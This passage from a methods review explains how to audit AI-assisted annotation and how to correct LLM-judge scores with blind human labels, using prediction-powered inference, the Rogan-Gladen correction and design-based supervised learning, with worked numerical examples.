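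The proof also assumes that the auditor is always right. If auditors miss a fifth of the errors they review, then at a target of 10% the share that remains is about

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28

The experiments didn't test this assumption. In the interview annotation experiment, GPT-5.2 replaced the human auditor and checked labels from two older, weaker models, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o-mini. Its judgements also defined what counted as an error, so it could not be wrong. Other experiments used existing human labels and treated those as correct too, and nobody had to review a suggestion while tired or inclined to trust it. The results are good evidence that the threshold adjusts as intended. A project with human auditors would also need planted errors or blind checks to measure how much its auditors miss.

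### What each check costs

The table estimates the extra human work for a project with 3,000 labels and ten annotators. It uses 54 seconds per label, the average for unassisted annotators in the New York part of the MIT experiment.

| Check | Extra work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 50 for each annotator | 7.5 hours |
| Blind random sample | 300 labels | 4.5 hours, plus settling differences |
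| Hidden suggestions | none, if the project keeps the labels | depends on how much time suggestions save |
| Planted errors | 50 reviews | 45 minutes, plus writing them |
| Time and edit records | reading the logs | very little |
| Dawid-Skene, three labels per item | 6,000 more labels | 90 hours |
| Codebook audit | about 500 reference labels, plus 5 to 10 documents per confusion | 7.5 hours, plus reading |
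| Selective auditing, with a fifth of labels below the threshold | 720 reviews | 11 hours |

Expert time costs more per hour, and a legal answer takes far longer than 54 seconds to grade, but the ranking should change little. For most projects, the blind random sample is the best place to start. It gives a direct estimate of the error rate for the whole dataset, and the same labels can later correct a model's average score. Any project that uses suggestions should hide some of them, because doing so costs very little. Dawid-Skene is good value only if the project already collects several labels per item.

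### What to disclose

Readers can judge these checks only if a project describes them. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), an earlier survey also led by Klie, identifies the failure to report them as an important problem even when the work was sound, because new projects copy the methods that established ones publish.

Users of a dataset labelled by a model need to know whose judgement the model was tuned to match, not just that experts labelled the data. In *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders agreed on only 34.8% of messages when they judged how intimate a user's disclosure was. The researchers tuned one prompt to each coder's labels. The prompt tuned to the first coder matched that coder on 75.2% of 35 test messages, but matched the second coder on only 41.0%. The team's annotation software, also called CALICO, keeps the codebook,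 the feedback and every version of the prompt, so a project can publish this history without reconstructing it.

A dataset's documentation should therefore include:

- who labelled the items, how the project trained them, and whether they could use AI
- what they saw before deciding, including model labels, explanations and other people's answers
- the full codebook, with any rules that the team agreed on in discussion
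- the model's exact version, the prompt, and whose labels the team used to tune it
- how many suggestions people accepted, changed, deleted and added
- which annotators the project removed and why, what replaced their labels, and the agreement figures before and after
- how the project drew its audit sample, whether the auditors worked blind, how many errors they found, and the margin of uncertainty
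- the individual labels from before adjudication, with a record of which came from people and which from a model

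## Correcting model scores with a human-labelled sample

If a model judge has graded 10,000 answers and people have graded a blind random sample of a few hundred, the human labels can be used to correct the judge's average score, as well as to estimate how many labels are wrong. The correction works even with a poor judge, because it is based on how far the judge's scores are from the human ones. It assumes that the human labels are sound, and labels from people who have seen the judge's verdicts can make a wrong result look more precise.

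### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the best-known method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), in *Science*, in 2023. For an average score, it has three steps:

1. Average the judge's scores over all the items.
2. Have people grade a random sample that the judge has also graded, and calculate the mean difference between the human score and the judge's.
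3. Add that difference to the judge's average.

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 chatbot answers. People grade another 400 answers, drawn at random from the same source, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 268 | 52 | 320 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

The mean difference is (280 − 320) / 400 = −0.10, so the corrected pass rate is

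0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70

The margin of error has two parts. The judge's average over 10,000 answers has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.000016. The difference between human and judge is −1 on 52 answers, +1 on 12 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 64/400 − 0.10² = 0.15. Dividing by the 400 answers gives 0.000375. At 95% confidence, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.000016 + 0.000375) = 0.039

or 3.9 points. The human labels alone would also give 70%, but with a margin of

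1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 0.045

or 4.5 points. It would take about 540 human labels to reach 3.9 points without the judge, so the judge has saved about 140. The judge's uncorrected score would be 80%, plus or minus 0.8 points, which is very precise and ten points too high.

### Correcting by the judge's error rates

An older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, comes from medical testing, where a test that misses some cases and raises false alarms gives a wrong figure for how common a disease is. It uses two error rates from the human-labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, here 268/280 = 0.957. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, here 68/120 = 0.567. The corrected pass rate is

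(judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.80 + 0.567 − 1) / (0.957 + 0.567 − 1) = 0.70

The two methods agree exactly because the judge passed 80% of both sets of answers. Their margins differ a lot, however. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by 0.524, which nearly doubles any chance error in the numerator. With the usual variance formula, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.000016 + 0.3² × 0.567 × 0.433 / 120 + 0.7² × 0.957 × 0.043 / 280) / 0.524 = 0.062

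or 6.2 points, which is worse than ignoring the judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI always has the smaller variance unless the judge is perfect.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction beats human labels alone. For this, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case, where half the answers deserve to pass. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

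### When the labellers have seen the judge's verdicts

Now suppose that the people who grade the 400 answers see the judge's verdict first. In half of the cases where they would have disagreed, they adopt it, which is plausible given the anchoring experiments described earlier. Of the 52 answers that only the judge would have passed, people now pass 26. Of the 12 that only they would have passed, they now fail 6. They therefore pass 280 + 26 − 6 = 300 answers, and the mean difference shrinks to (300 − 320) / 400 = −0.05:

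0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75

Only 32 disagreements remain, so the variance of the difference falls to 32/400 − 0.05² = 0.0775, and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.000016 + 0.0775 / 400) = 0.028

The project would report 75%, plus or minus 2.8 points, an interval that excludes the 70% from blind labelling.

| Disagreements in which people adopt the judge's verdict | Agreement with the judge | Corrected pass rate | Margin |
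|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 70% | ±3.9 points |
| Half | 92% | 75% | ±2.8 points |
| All | 100% | 80% | ±0.8 points |

The margin shrinks because the formula measures uncertainty by how much people and the judge disagree, and copying the judge's verdicts reduces that disagreement. The Rogan-Gladen correction fails in the same way. Sensitivity rises to 0.98 and specificity to 0.74, the estimate is again 75%, and its margin falls from 6.2 points to 3.6. Using the human labels alone doesn't help either, because they now average 75%. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The project needs labels from people who haven't seen the judge's verdicts.

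Blind labels can also be wrong. If 70% of answers truly deserve to pass and people misjudge 5% of the good answers and 5% of the bad ones, they will pass

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68

of the answers, and PPI will settle on 68% however many labels the project collects. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for known human error rates, but recovering the judge's true error rates this way requires its mistakes to be independent of people's mistakes once the right answer is fixed. Copying violates this condition, and so does a shared weakness for confident-sounding answers. Estimating the human error rates also takes a set of more carefully checked labels, which adds its own uncertainty to the result.

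On subjective tasks there may be no true pass rate to recover, in which case the 70% is the rate at which this group of people passes answers. Xu, Liu and colleagues warn that when a task is ambiguous, tuning a model to agree with people more closely than the ambiguity allows can fit the model to their noise and personal biases.

### How much weight to give the judge

Plain PPI applies the judge's scores at full strength, which can make the result worse if the judge is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ:

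estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all items − judge's average in the sample)

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives plain PPI. The project estimates the best value from the sample. In the blind example, both people and the judge pass 67% of answers, compared with 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% if their verdicts were unrelated. The best weight divides this difference by the variance of the judge's verdicts, with a small adjustment for the size of the two sets:

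λ = (0.67 − 0.56) / 0.16 × 10,000 / 10,400 = 0.66

The margin falls from 3.9 points to 3.6. With the contaminated labels, the same calculation gives λ = 0.81. Copying makes the judge appear more reliable, so tuning the weight increases the judge's influence and doesn't protect against copying.

The correlation ρ between a judge's scores and people's limits how much the judge can add. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of judge scores, the margin of error from human labels alone is multiplied by √(1 − ρ²). In the blind example ρ is 0.6, so adding judge scores to 400 human labels can give at most the precision of 400 / (1 − 0.36) = 625 human labels. The limit would be about 2,100 labels at a correlation of 0.9, but only about 440 at 0.3.

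Preferences between chatbots are often near the lower end. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to label about 55,000 pairwise comparisons and found that it agreed with people on 68.34%. If each side wins half the time, that is a correlation of

2 × 0.6834 − 1 = 0.37

which makes the margin at most 7% narrower. Plain PPI would make it about 13% *wider*, because people and the judge disagree on 32% of items, and this variance of 0.32 exceeds the 0.25 of the human labels alone. The paper tries to improve on this by training a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 and people will agree, and filtering the comparisons accordingly.

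Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using 414 to 494 votes for each pair, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the human sample. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. The uncorrected scores were unreliable. For some pairs, their 90% confidence intervals never contained the true win rate.

| Correction | Average width of the 90% interval |
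|---|---|
| Weighted PPI | 27 to 30 points |
| Plain PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

Weighted PPI is clearly the best of the three. But analysing the same 41 to 49 human votes alone with the ordinary formula would give intervals about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing here. In theory, a well-chosen weight never does worse than human labels alone, but this result applies only to large samples, and a weight estimated from fewer than 50 votes is uncertain.

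### Choosing which answers people label

Some answers can have a higher chance of being sampled than others. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) propose labelling more of the answers on which the model is unsure, and weighting each label to correct for the uneven selection. Unlike routing, which sends uncertain answers to people to be fixed, this method aims to improve the estimate for the whole set, so the sample must also include some answers on which the model is confident.

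Suppose that the judge is unsure about 2,000 of the 10,000 answers, and that these contain three quarters of its disagreements with people. The two would then disagree on 60% of the doubtful answers and 5% of the others. The project labels 200 answers from each group. Assuming the same mix of wrong passes and wrong fails in both groups, the difference between human and judge has a variance of 0.46 in the doubtful group and 0.049 in the other, and the margin is

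1.96 × √(0.2² × 0.46 / 200 + 0.8² × 0.049 / 200 + 0.000016) = 0.032

The margin is 3.2 points, compared with 3.9 for a simple random sample of 400. But if the judge's uncertainty scores are uninformative, both groups have a variance of 0.15 and the margin is 4.5 points, no better than without the judge. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses this problem and notes that uncertainty scores can also become unreliable when the new data differ from the training data.

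The weighting is essential. A project that already routes doubtful items to people can't simply reuse those labels as its sample. In this example, the judge's pass rate on the doubtful answers is 37.5 points above people's, so applying that difference to the whole set would give a pass rate of 42.5% instead of 70%. A project can use an uneven sample only if it knows each item's chance of selection and that chance is never zero, which rules out labels from whichever answers came first or seemed interesting.

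Leaderboards that use earlier votes to choose which two models people compare next have a related problem. Most versions of PPI assume that this choice doesn't depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a method for such rankings.

### When the answers change

Projects would like to label a sample once and keep using it. Suppose that next month's questions are harder and only half the answers deserve to pass. The judge's error rates stay the same, so it passes

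0.957 × 0.5 + 0.433 × 0.5 = 0.695

of the answers. PPI with last month's correction of −10 points gives 59.5%, which is nearly ten points too high. Rogan-Gladen gives the right result:

(0.695 + 0.567 − 1) / 0.524 = 0.50

Lee and colleagues show that the older method remains unbiased when the true pass rate changes, as long as the judge treats good and bad answers as it did before. This is the main argument for the method, and why they prefer it despite its wider margins.

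That condition often fails when the answers come from a different model. Suppose model A is the chatbot in the example, with a true pass rate of 70%. Model B is worse, at 65%, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge's specificity on them is only 0.45. The judge passes 81.5% of B's answers. Correcting this with the error rates from A gives

(0.815 + 0.567 − 1) / 0.524 = 0.73

and B appears to be three points better than A when it is really five points worse.

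*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler measures a judge by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the number the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by. A J of 0 means the judge is equally likely to mark right and wrong answers as correct.

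| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers, so the cause can't simply be that a judge is lenient towards models from its own developer. Correcting both models' scores with one model's error rates gave a negative difference with high confidence, when the true difference was positive.

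Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. A large difference shows that sharing the error rates is unsafe, but a difference close to zero doesn't prove that it's safe. This check requires human labels on both models' answers, so sharing the rates saves much less labelling than expected. PPI requires those labels from the start. For most comparisons between models, labelling a fresh random sample for each one is probably sounder, and Rogan-Gladen is best kept for repeated tests of the same kind of system.

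### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to know more than an average, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more of some theme than another's. Errors that are more common in one group than the other can distort such comparisons even when overall accuracy is high. Suppose 70% of the texts in each of two groups contain the theme, and a model misses it in 5% of those texts in the first group and 15% in the second but makes no other errors. The model finds the theme in 66.5% of the first group and 59.5% of the second. With 2,000 texts in each group, the model labels 93% of all texts correctly, yet this false difference of seven points is more than four times its standard error.

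PPI can also correct regressions, the standard tool for such questions. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a similar method for social scientists, design-based supervised learning. It has four steps:

1. Researchers pick documents for experts to label, with a known probability for each document.
2. They divide all the documents into groups. For each group, they train a program to predict the expert's label from the model's label and other features, using only expert-labelled documents from the other groups.
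3. They give each document a corrected label. If no expert has read it, this is the prediction. Otherwise it is the prediction plus (expert label − prediction) / probability of selection.
4. They use the corrected labels in the regression.

If experts read 100 of 10,000 documents, each document's probability is 0.01. For a document with a prediction of 0.8 and an expert label of 0, the corrected label is

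0.8 + (0 − 0.8) / 0.01 = −79.2

The corrected value is meaningless as a label for one document, but that document represents 100 in the collection, and over many documents the corrections balance out. Dividing the documents into groups matters because a program tested on the documents it was trained on would look more accurate than it is.

The experiments used models that are now long out of date. In a dataset on misinformation, the language model flan-ul2 labelled 77.6% of texts correctly, but the share of misinformation estimated directly from its labels was off by nine points. The 95% confidence intervals for that estimate contained the right value less than 1% of the time. With 100 expert labels, the new method removed the bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. In a dataset on toxicity, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time,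 the method improved on expert labels alone by just 0.1 points. The method suits collections that are complete before labelling starts, because researchers can't assign a selection probability to documents that don't exist yet.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes findings

A correction is also useful because researchers can set up a model judge in many ways. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings, while replacing words with synonyms made little difference. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that models with similar overall scores can differ enough to change scientific conclusions.

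Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to a wrong finding, which they call LLM hacking. In the replication of 37 annotation tasks mentioned earlier, they ran 18 models with at least five prompts per task and used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They counted a finding as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels.

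The first question was whether someone could produce a wrong result on purpose by choosing the model and prompt. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%.

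These figures partly reflect the number of options. With 18 models and five prompts, a researcher can choose among 90 analyses. Even with perfect labels, 90 independent tests would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. But restricting the choice to the seven best models still allowed false positives in 69.7% of cases. Readers of a published study usually can't find out how many combinations its researchers tried.

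Honest researchers who pick one reasonable setup can also go wrong. With GPT-4o, the best model in the study, 26.3% of the hypotheses without a real difference gave a false positive. Among those with one, the model's labels missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed it in 4.3%. The study combines these into an overall risk:

(0.263 + 0.317 + 0.043) / 2 = 0.31

For the smallest models, the risk was about 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels. These numbers are averages of two error rates, so they don't mean that a third of published findings based on model labels are wrong.

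Some of the errors are also less serious than they sound. If human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the result counts as a missed effect, though the two barely differ. Error rates were highest near the significance threshold. The models could write at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words), too few to reason before answering, and newer models would probably do better. But accuracy alone doesn't remove the risk. In one task, some setups had an F1 of 93% and still led to wrong findings half the time, which can happen when errors fall unevenly between the groups being compared.

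Baumann and colleagues then tested 21 ways of using human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left false positives at 30% to 38%. Design-based supervised learning reduced them substantially, and confidence-driven inference, which combines active sampling with a weighted correction, brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, the corrected analyses missed far more real effects, by up to 60 percentage points. An uncorrected analysis finds more effects, both real and false, because its margins of error leave out the uncertainty in thousands of model labels.

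More surprisingly, human labels alone often did best. With 100 of them, false positives were around 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower on average than for any method that also used the model's labels. This fits the Chatbot Arena results, where the judges were too weak to help much. It is also consistent with the theory, in which adding the model's labels helps only when the sample is large enough and those labels closely match people's. A project can check this before relying on a correction by calculating the margin of error with and without the judge.

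Corrections limit the effect of prompt choice. If a new prompt makes the judge pass 90% of answers instead of 80%, its pass rate should also rise by about 10 points relative to the human labels in the sample, so the corrected estimate should hardly change. But researchers who try many prompts can still choose the corrected result they like best. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the models, prompts and tests in advance, and reporting every combination tried.

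Registration is hard to enforce because anyone can run a released model privately before registering the analysis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis using a model that has not been released yet, so they can't try it first. They have to wait for the release, and they need a fresh check against blind human labels because nobody can know in advance how accurate the model will be on their task.
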